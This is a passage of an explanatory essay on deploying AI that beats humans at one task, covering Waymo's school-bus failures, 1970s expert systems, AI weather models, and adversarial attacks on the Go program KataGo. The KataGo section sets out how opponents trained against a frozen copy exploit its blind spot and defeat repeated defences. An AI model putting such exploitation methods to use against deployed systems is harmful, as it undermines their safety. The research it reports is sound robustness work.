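# Whether AI should be deployed once it beats humans on one task, without waiting for general intelligence

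## The question, the positions and the terms

Artificial intelligence often surpasses people at one task long before it can match their general abilities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. That limitation is harmless in a board game, but for tasks like driving or reading medical scans, people must decide whether to use a system as soon as it outperforms them or wait until it also has something like a person's general understanding of the world.

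One example is Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo cars with no human driver had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. But Waymo cars have also repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children with their red lights flashing.

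The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of one such incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three human drivers passed the bus. The car sent a prompt to a remote agent in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver passed before the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth human driver, and there was no crash.

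The two facts about that car are consistent, because a crash rate doesn't count a car that passes a bus illegally and hits nobody. But they support opposite answers to whether the car should be on the road. The issue was still unresolved in November 2026, when the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to examine whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review came after the company said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

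### Terms

A *narrow system* is an AI system built or approved for one kind of task, whatever else it can do. Deep Blue is a clear example. *General intelligence* is the ability to handle most tasks a person can, including new ones, without being redesigned for each. A taxi driver has it, being able to drive, calm a frightened passenger and learn a different trade. Usage varies a good deal. *Superhuman?*, an essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, sets the far higher bar of "a machine that can do any task better than a human".

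A system is *superhuman on a task* when it does better than a stated group of people on a stated measure of that task. Mollick's essay describes a trial in which 149 actors playing patients exchanged text messages with either a primary care doctor or a medical model from Google. Human doctors rated the model ahead on 28 of 32 characteristics and level on the other four. On those ratings, the model was superhuman at text chat relative to 20 primary care doctors, but the result is not evidence that it can examine a patient by hand.

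The *comparator* is the people or existing practice that an AI system is compared with. For driverless cars, one comparator is the average driver, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo also uses a stricter one, which Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes as a hypothetical driver who is always attentive and never tired. A car could drive better than the average driver but worse than this hypothetical one. A *deployment threshold* is the level of performance or evidence at which a system may be used for real work. For example, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require them to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

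*Weak inference* is a poor ability to work out what to do in a case that stored knowledge or training does not cover. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, gives an example. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users, a car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. A human driver knows that the bus has stopped so that children can get on and off. One can also read this as an ordinary software defect, which is how Waymo treated it. Much of the disagreement about when to deploy AI is over whether such failures are bugs to fix one at a time or symptoms of a missing ability.

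An *unfamiliar case* is a situation unlike those in a system's training or testing; researchers call the general problem distribution shift. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a parade in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*. A driver who has rarely seen a parade sees a crowd, stops and waits. A car's software might do the same, or it might fail to connect the crowd with anything it has learned about individual pedestrians.

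The usual protections are operating limits and fallbacks. *Operating limits* are the stated conditions within which a system may work, such as places, weather, patients or inputs. For example, Austin's school district asked Waymo not to operate around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. A *fallback* is the person, older system or safe stop that takes over when the system cannot cope. The agent in Michigan served as one on January 12 and gave the wrong answer. Fallbacks can also be too slow. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped because they were waiting for their remote operators, the engineer Missy Cummings said in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026).

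### How the line between narrow and general blurred

Deep Blue was "narrow" because it could only play chess. A general-purpose language model can draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis and write software, but a hospital might approve it for only one of those jobs. The model is then narrow only because the hospital restricts its use, and somebody has to enforce that restriction.

The skill of these models is also very uneven, in ways that human experience does not predict. One Useful Thing, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, notes that the model could diagnose well and still get simple arithmetic wrong when writing a prescription. Newer models have closed that gap and many like it, but a high score on one task is still weaker evidence about related tasks for a model than for a person. An examiner need not check whether a doctor who diagnoses well can multiply, because the doctor almost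 certainly can. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to test it on each task separately.

Driving software now mixes the two kinds of system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it looks clear, this component can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A separate onboard software layer then checks the path that the learned model proposes. Rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further by developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and they describe these as capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo has tried this approach but declined to adopt it, telling Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that on its own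 it does not meet the company's safety bar at scale. Axios points out that Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, since strict standards favour the firm with the longest record.

"Wait for general intelligence" is a less definite instruction than it once was, because narrow products already contain some general knowledge and there may be no particular day when the rest arrives.

### The argument for deploying now

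Set out as premises, the argument is short:

1. The system does the task better than the present practice.
2. The task is separable from the rest of the job.
3. People can contain the system's failures outside the task.
4. Delay has a cost.
5. Therefore, deploy now.

Crash rates per mile and trials that compare software with doctors on the same scans are both evidence on whether AI beats humans at a task. The strength of that evidence depends on the outcome in question. According to calculations in a 2016 paper, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The insurance institute's study covered about 50 million driverless miles, which is enough to support some conclusions about ordinary crashes but too few to settle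 the question of fatal ones.

Separability is easy to overlook because jobs are often named after their main task. A taxi driver also helps passengers who have luggage, use wheelchairs or are confused about where they are going. People have so far tended to manage this range of needs better than robots, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article. Mollick's essay likewise distinguishes a machine that beats the average expert at one clearly defined task from one that does so at every task in the expert's job. The relevant evidence is what happens to the remaining work, and to the people who do it, once software takes over the main task.

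The school buses and the power cut are relevant to containment. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, gives a reason to think containment is harder with machines than with people. Human drivers react to a surprise in different ways, while cars running the same software all react alike, so one gap in the software can cause the same failure in every car at once. He told the journalist Junko Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that a 98% success rate is not so great across a thousand cars, because it leaves twenty in trouble, possibly during an earthquake. A good average record gives little warning of such a failure, because the event that would expose the gap may not yet have happened.

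The main evidence for the harm caused by delay is the harm done by existing practice, together with models such as the RAND Corporation's, which compares road deaths under early and late introduction of self-driving cars.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if delay does more harm than the failures that nobody manages to contain, and if early deployment doesn't set back later deployment by turning the public against it. Most of the serious disagreement is about these two conditions, and few people dispute that delay does some harm.

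### Four positions

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, would *deploy on narrow superiority*. Doctors stop a clinical trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. In a *New York Times* essay, he applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in a country where more than 39,000 people died in crashes in a year. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he called the school bus incidents serious, but asked listeners to consider the alternative, human drivers who illegally pass school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year and can't be corrected by a software update. His comparison with human drivers is fair, and the scene in Austin supports it. His confidence in a quick fix looks less justified now that the regulator is asking why the incidents continued.

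Others would *wait until the system can also reason about unusual cases*. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that machine learning works from the bottom up, from sensor data, and lacks the top-down reasoning people use to fill in what they cannot see. A driver who meets a stop sign half hidden by leaves infers what it is and stops. Engineers can collect more pictures of leafy signs, but such surprises are endless, and companies gave their impressive demonstrations in sunshine on well-marked roads. She wanted clear criteria and certification before any public release. The millions of driverless miles since 2021 are strong evidence against the idea that these systems were too immature to release at all, but much weaker evidence against her point about novel situations.

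A third camp would *deploy only within operating limits and with a fallback*. Its supporters would find out where the system performs well, use it only there, plan for what happens when it cannot cope, and keep measuring its performance. They hold that nobody has to settle what the system understands. The UN forum's rules come close to this approach. Manufacturers must show that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor and report its performance after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls the approach a "safety case", meaning a structured argument from evidence in place of a single pass mark. Its success depends on how well people know where the system fails. The car in Austin failed on an ordinary street in clear weather, even though it had a fallback.

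The last position, proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is to *build narrow systems and never general ones*. It concerns what to build as well as when to use it. The strongest argument for it is that the benefits people want, such as fewer crashes and earlier diagnoses, come from systems for particular tasks, which testers can check against a particular job. A system that outdoes people at everything can't be checked that way, and a mistake with it might be impossible to reverse. Someone who holds this view can support deploying the robotaxi now, though it is awkward for them that part of it was trained using Gemini, a more general model.

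### Better, useful, cheaper, legitimate

A system is *better* if its results beat a comparator's. Whether it is *useful* depends on what else the same money and effort could do. People in this debate often answer one question with evidence about the other. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the transport writer David Zipper (2026) disputes that robotaxis have been proven safer, and adds that even if they had been, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Good crash data would not refute that second point. Likewise, evidence that software finds more tumours does not show whether patients live longer, which requires a different study.

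A system that is better than humans is not necessarily *cheaper*. For a while, an older used car may cost less than the same amount of travel by robotaxi, as *Regulating Robotaxis* notes, though not everyone can afford the car. The opposite case matters more for policy. An employer may adopt a system that is worse than its staff because it costs less, and the argument from superiority does not support that decision.

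Whether a deployment is *legitimate* depends on who has the right to expose other people to the risk, and who is responsible for the harm. Schneier contrasts Slotkin's argument with one from the co-author of a forthcoming book on autonomous driving, who also reasons from medicine but reaches the opposite result. He or she argues that a company testing a cancer drug cannot escape the rules on trials by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. This is a weak reply to the statistics, since regulators do judge a drug by comparing deaths with and without it, but a stronger point about permission, because patients in a trial have agreed to take part and pedestrians have not. The public has acted on something like that distinction before. According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes: an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi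 dragged one whom another vehicle had struck. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that he wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of isolated incidents. People regard deaths caused by computers differently from those caused by human drivers, and Schneier expects this difference to change as they gain more experience of the former.

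## How a system can beat experts and still reason poorly

In the 1970s, researchers built programs called expert systems that matched specialists at one job but failed outside it. They wrote the rules by hand, so anyone who reads them can see where the skill came from, which is much harder with today's neural networks.

### Competence from stored knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began building such programs with colleagues in 1965. He concluded in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from the specialist knowledge stored in it, and much less from its method of inference, the procedure that draws conclusions from that knowledge. "Our agents must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor," he wrote. This idea became known as the *knowledge principle*. He thought people were much the same,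 since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

His opening example was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. A patient breathed in and out through a tube, a computer measured flow rates and volumes, and PUFF turned the measurements into a written diagnosis. It had 55 rules, which engineers extracted from one lung specialist by working through 100 cases. One rule had four conditions: at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in gas exchange, a total lung capacity of at least 110% of the predicted value, and an unusually large share of air left in the lungs after breathing out. If all four held, there was strong evidence of emphysema, rated 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1.

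No textbook contained these rules. Feigenbaum thought that experts know more than they realize, and that an engineer can get at this knowledge only by watching them handle many specific cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised by the gaps and contradictions that new cases revealed, and the engineers patched most of them. On 150 further cases, PUFF and the expert agreed between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the team required. Agreement with an expert can't show that a program is better than the expert, but it was a good result for less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

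The engineers built PUFF by taking MYCIN, an earlier program about infections, and replacing its infection rules with rules about lungs. They kept the same inference procedure, and with the new rules it performed like a lung specialist. That is strong evidence for the knowledge principle, at least on tasks of this kind. It also shows how little information such a program has for handling a case that falls between its rules. The emphysema rule, for example, compares measurements with thresholds but contains no information about what lungs do.

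### MYCIN, step by step

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It eventually had about 500 rules. One was roughly that if the patient has a bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

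MYCIN worked from the conclusion back to the evidence, a method called backward chaining:

1. It started with a goal, such as identifying the organism.
2. It found every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal.
3. It made each condition of those rules a new goal, such as establishing how the bacteria had entered, and looked for rules about that.
4. When no rule could settle a condition, it put a question to the doctor.
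5. It then passed the answers back up the chain, totalled the evidence for each organism and chose drugs to cover the likely ones.

A doctor who wondered why MYCIN needed some fact could ask, and the program would display the rule it was working on.

The evidence was rarely conclusive, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a *certainty factor* between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). It multiplied the rule's own number by the certainty of the rule's weakest condition. Suppose the doctor is only 0.8 sure that the bacteria came from the gut and is certain of the rest. The *Bacteroides* rule then contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supports the same organism at 0.4, MYCIN combines the two positive factors with this formula:

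CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.56 and certainty, giving 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

The formula treats every rule as a separate piece of evidence. If two rules at 0.7 both depend on the same laboratory report, MYCIN still combines them into 0.91, although the report is only one piece of evidence. Rule writers had to prevent this by putting related evidence into a single rule. In *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe describe an experiment in which the team rounded the certainty factors to increasingly coarse scales. The advice changed little until only a few levels were left, which again suggests that MYCIN's competence came from the content of its rules rather than the precision of its numbers.

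Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). For each of ten meningitis cases, they collected ten treatment plans: one from MYCIN, five from infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the plans without knowing their source. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%.

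On this measure, MYCIN outperformed all five of those specialists, but it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, it is safer to say that MYCIN was as good as the best specialist. The judges also rejected about a third of its plans, which suggests that experts in this field often disagreed with each other.

MYCIN never entered routine use. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, and the program ran on a shared research computer with no link to hospital records. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and nobody had settled who would be liable for bad advice. Weak inference was only one of its problems, and perhaps not the decisive one. PUFF used the same inference procedure and did go into regular service. Its data came straight from an instrument, and a physician reviewed its reports.

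MYCIN had no concept of a patient as someone who could die during treatment. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). When MYCIN was told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of dehydration long before the course ended. McCarthy added that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, so the program could be useful to someone who already had the knowledge it lacked.

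### XCON, the one that was deployed

Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers in so many combinations that two customers rarely ordered the same one. Before assembly, technicians had to check each order for missing parts, such as a cable or a power supply, and work out where everything would go in the cabinets. XCON, a program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed under the name R1, took over much of this work starting in 1980. It started with the list of parts and applied rules until it had a complete and workable layout.

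By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders. It is usually credited with 95% to 98% accuracy and savings of around $25 million a year. Those figures come from inside Digital, but the company also kept paying for the program for years, which is better evidence of its value.

Every new product made some of XCON's rules wrong and required new ones, and the program grew from fewer than 1,000 rules to more than 6,000 by 1987. Its maintainers expected to change about half of the rules each year. Eventually they had to reorganise the whole program because it had become too hard to predict how a new rule would interact with the old ones. Digital's own engineers decided when XCON would face unfamiliar cases, and people added the missing knowledge before each case caused much trouble.

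XCON had no more common sense than MYCIN. But it worked on a finite catalogue of parts that its owner controlled, and its typical mistake was a missing cable, which a technician would notice during assembly. Differences like these explain at least as well as any difference in accuracy why XCON was deployed and MYCIN wasn't.

### Brittleness, and the attempt to cure it

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that expert systems are *brittle*, meaning that they perform very well inside their specialty but abruptly lose all competence at its edge. People's performance declines more gradually because they can respond to a surprise by falling back on more general knowledge or an analogy with another field. Lenat liked to illustrate the problem with a skin-disease program that answers questions about a rusty old car and concludes that the car has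 measles.

Feigenbaum had ranked knowledge above inference ten years earlier, and the remedy in the 1987 paper is consistent with that. He and Lenat thought that apparent bad reasoning was mostly missing knowledge, of a kind so obvious that no specialist would think to mention it, such as that people can't be in two places at once or that cars don't catch diseases. In their view, a program with enough of this knowledge could handle the unexpected with ordinary inference, and could eventually learn most of the rest by reading.

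Lenat had already begun to test the idea in 1984, when he started Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, with a staff who wrote common-sense facts and rules in formal logic. He expected the project to take about a decade. It became a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and was still running when he died in 2023. By then Cyc contained tens of millions of statements, which had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work. Cycorp found paying customers for particular applications, but Cyc never reached the point at which it could learn most things by reading. It may have needed still more knowledge, or common sense may not be a list of facts, and the project's results don't settle which explanation is right. Language models later learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it down as rules. In his last year Lenat and Gary Marcus, who described the parade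 problem for driverless cars, proposed combining such models with a system like Cyc because they did not trust the models' reasoning.

Pioneers of expert systems, including Feigenbaum and Lenat, met in 2018 to discuss the industry's collapse around 1990, and they looked beyond brittleness to explain it. The contents of the meeting's transcript, Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), include company leadership, a lack of market opportunity and customer support, complexity, and scalability.

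In the 1980s a reasonable person could have advised Digital to hold XCON back until programs had common sense, since Lenat hoped Cyc would supply it within ten years. Digital would still have been waiting when Compaq bought it in 1998. The same advice about MYCIN would have been easier to defend, because a wrong answer could kill someone. But even then the sensible course would have been to use MYCIN with a doctor in charge of the treatment, since nobody knew how long the wait would be.

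### The same pattern in Go

Hand-written rules have obvious gaps. The board game Go is a good place to check whether a system that learns from enormous experience also has gaps that matter. Its rules are simple, the best programs are far stronger than any person, and a program that learns by playing against itself faces an opponent searching for its mistakes in every game.

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When choosing a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it couldn't see inside the network.

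The researchers' first opponent won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. They blocked this with a simple fix and trained a second opponent, which steered games towards certain large groups of stones whose safety KataGo badly misjudges. It won 97% of games against KataGo, even with KataGo searching enough to play well beyond the level of the best humans. Training this opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

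The opponent that beats the Go program KataGo plays poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats amateurs, so the opponent can only be winning by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the game records, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without any help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same approach against several other leading programs. As far as the researchers knew, professionals and enthusiasts had not found the weakness in years of use.

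KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning also gave almost no warning of a loss. It stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the decisive capture. Anyone relying on it to decide when to call for help would have called too late.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that showed the weakness. The original opponent soon lost nearly every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same approach.

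Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- *More practice on the weak positions.* KataGo's own training had by then included over twice as much of this, and newly trained opponents still beat it.
- *An arms race.* The researchers alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo handled nearly everything it had met before. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, then beat it in 81% of games at a superhuman level of search.
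- *A different kind of network.* They built a professional-level program around a transformer, the design behind language models, and it had the same weakness.

In the results below, neither heavier search nor about 17 months of repairs removed the problem. The results don't show a precise trend because they come from different opponents, each trained or retrained for the version it faced.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Opponent's win rate | Source |
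|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, after first repairs | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

Searching 10 million positions can take more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, so extra search isn't a practical cure.

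The likely cause is that groups of this kind seldom come up when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and what it learns about other groups doesn't carry over. The variations that the new opponents found look much alike to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated blind spot, involving a rule that almost never affects the best move. KataGo's network had apparently learned to ignore the rule, which is harmless except in games where it matters.

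Go is too complex for anyone to calculate perfect play, so researchers can't count all of KataGo's errors. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero, the self-play method on which KataGo's training is based, on two small games where researchers can count every error. The paper concludes that superhuman play is not the same as perfect play. In one game, the standard method failed badly until the researchers added a training signal that pointed to the mathematical pattern behind perfect play. They already knew that pattern, much as PUFF's engineers could write down what their specialist knew. The paper acknowledges that two small games are weak evidence about anything larger.

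After these tests, KataGo released its first transformer models in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August, according to its project page. The new models are stronger and more efficient than their predecessors, but the page gives no results against opponents trained to exploit them. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness.

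The most recent public result is from July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. A computer estimated his chance of winning at 99% when that game began. He lost the first game and won the next two by avoiding fights and quietly building territory, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). That sounds like good conventional Go, and neither report describes him using KataGo's known blind spot. The match is therefore evidence of how large KataGo's advantage is, but not of whether anyone has repaired the blind spot.

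It is unclear how far the Go result generalises. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and few deployed systems face an opponent who can practise against a copy of them thousands of times. But Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The result matters most for tasks in which someone gains from the system's failure, such as detecting fraud or defending a network, and less for tasks such as weather forecasting, where no one is trying to mislead the system.

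### Weather models and record heat

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. An AI weather model learns from decades of weather data which atmospheric conditions tend to follow others. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while the conventional model needs a supercomputer. AI models are now often more accurate on average.

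AI weather models seem likely to struggle with record-breaking weather. A record temperature has no precedent in that place's history, so a model trained on past weather might produce a forecast too close to the temperatures in its training data, whereas the equations of physics apply at 41°C just as they do at 31°C. Early evidence supported this concern. A global study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, especially for heat, and did worse than the leading physics-based model.

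Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize average squared error, which is best done by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, such a model should forecast 39°C, even though it has correctly detected an even chance of extreme heat. The physics-based model's single run simulates one possible outcome, so it could well forecast 42°C.

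Testing forecasts only on record-breaking days makes the bias worse, because it favors forecasts that predict records too often. Someone who forecast a record every day would score very well on that test.

Wessel and colleagues compared models that give probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the physics-based *ensemble*, a set of parallel forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The test covered temperatures over land worldwide in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any at the same location, in the same month and at the same hour of the day, between 1979 and 2017.

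Both AI models were better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at forecasting three days ahead whether a record would be broken, WeatherNext 2 by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with between 9% and 21% for the two AI models. For London on July 19, 2022, for example, every physics-based forecast ECMWF made three and a half days earlier was too cool.

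Both AI models' probabilities were also reliable, with forecast and actual frequencies of records nearly matching, while records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble had indicated. Weather services usually correct their raw forecasts statistically before issuing them, so the researchers also tested a corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble. It missed about as few records as the AI models, but it now forecast too many, and its improvement on the main score was only 14%.

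Single-forecast AI models may also contain more information about extremes than their raw output suggests. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) estimates how accurate each model could be after ideal statistical correction. On record-breaking events, the AI models had more potential accuracy than the physics-based ones, and one of them, GraphCast, beat ECMWF's high-resolution model for every variable and type of record in the study. Forecasters can't use that potential accuracy until someone makes the correction.

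For heat, then, the most natural example of weak inference in a learned system is largely an artefact of measurement. A plausible reason is that a record temperature for London is ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on data from the whole world has seen many hot afternoons, so these cases may have been less unfamiliar than they looked. An event without precedent anywhere would be a harder test. The main result also covers only one year and one variable, and case studies of individual storms have found that AI models underestimate the strongest winds.

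ECMWF put its own AI forecasting system into operation in February 2025, added an AI ensemble that July, and runs both alongside its physics-based system. The physics-based system is more than a backup. Wessel and colleagues note that most AI models still depend on physics-based methods to work out the current state of the atmosphere, which is where every forecast begins. Forecasters can also compare the AI and physics-based forecasts, and a large disagreement is a reason to look more closely.

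### Four questions about unfamiliar cases

None of these systems had general intelligence. Whether it was sensible to use them depended instead on how often unfamiliar cases arose, how bad an error in one would be, whether the system could detect cases it couldn't handle, and whether a fallback could take over.

The answers combine in a simple way. Let *p* be the share of cases that are unfamiliar and *L* the extra harm, compared with existing practice, when the system gets one wrong. Let *d* be the share of unfamiliar cases that the system detects, and *f* the share of those that the fallback then handles properly. If we assume pessimistically that the system fails in every unfamiliar case that isn't rescued, the expected extra harm per case is:

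p × L × (1 − d × f)

Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and an error in an unfamiliar case does 500 times as much harm as the system does good in an ordinary one. Even with no detection or fallback, the expected harm is only half the benefit, and waiting for better reasoning would be a mistake. If an error instead does 5,000 times as much harm as that good, the expected harm is five times the benefit, and the system is worth using only if detection and fallback are both very good. If the system detects 90% of unfamiliar cases and the fallback handles 90% of those correctly, 81% of unfamiliar cases are handled correctly, which is just enough for the benefit to exceed the harm.

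A system needs both a way to detect when it is uncertain and a reliable fallback, because either is worth little without the other. A Waymo car in Austin flagged its uncertainty about a school bus, but the remote agent gave it the wrong answer.

The frequency of unfamiliar cases is hard to estimate and can change. For XCON, it rose whenever Digital released a new product. In Go, the dangerous positions were so rare in normal play that nobody had noticed them, but they came up in almost every game once an opponent tried to create them. A long record of normal use is therefore good evidence about this frequency only if conditions stay the same and nobody benefits from provoking failures.

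A system's confidence in its output is not enough to detect poor reasoning. MYCIN's certainty factors measured how strongly its rules supported a conclusion, but could not indicate that the rules left out something important. KataGo's estimate was most misleading when it mattered. A narrow system can do better, as the best AI weather models did when their probabilities stayed reliable even for record heat. But weather forecasters can check their probabilities against what happened every day, and most people who deploy AI have far less to check against.

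A fallback has to be better than the system in the cases it takes over, and an older or more familiar method may not be. Someone who distrusted the AI forecasts of record heat in 2022 and relied on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble instead would have missed more of the records.

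## What it takes to show that a system beats humans

The argument for deploying now assumes that a system does the task better than people do. To check this, someone has to decide which people to compare the system with, which errors to count, which cases to include and how much doubt to accept, and any of these decisions can reverse the result.

### Which humans

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "superhuman" could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual, or all of humanity working together. A driving system could also be compared with whoever would otherwise have done the job. Cruise compared its robotaxis' first million miles with more than 5.6 million miles by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. This was sensible because many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have called an Uber, but ride-hail drivers' crashes are hard to count.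 The ride-hail study assumed that any impact at 5 mph or more carried a meaningful risk of injury, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warns that some of the counting would make the human drivers look worse than they are.

The always-attentive human driver that Waymo tests its system against is a computer model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's response times come from human drivers who were watching the road. Engineers can make the model respond faster or slower, much like choosing a better or worse percentile of the population. They rightly use a faster model for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles. But because Waymo chooses how good the human benchmark is, outsiders can learn little from a pass without knowing the setting.

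The human and the machine should also face the same conditions. Companies often aim for *positive risk balance*, meaning that the car is safer than a human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national death rate as the human baseline, because the baseline should match the places and conditions in which the car operates. The US rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Even within one study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

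### Two kinds of error

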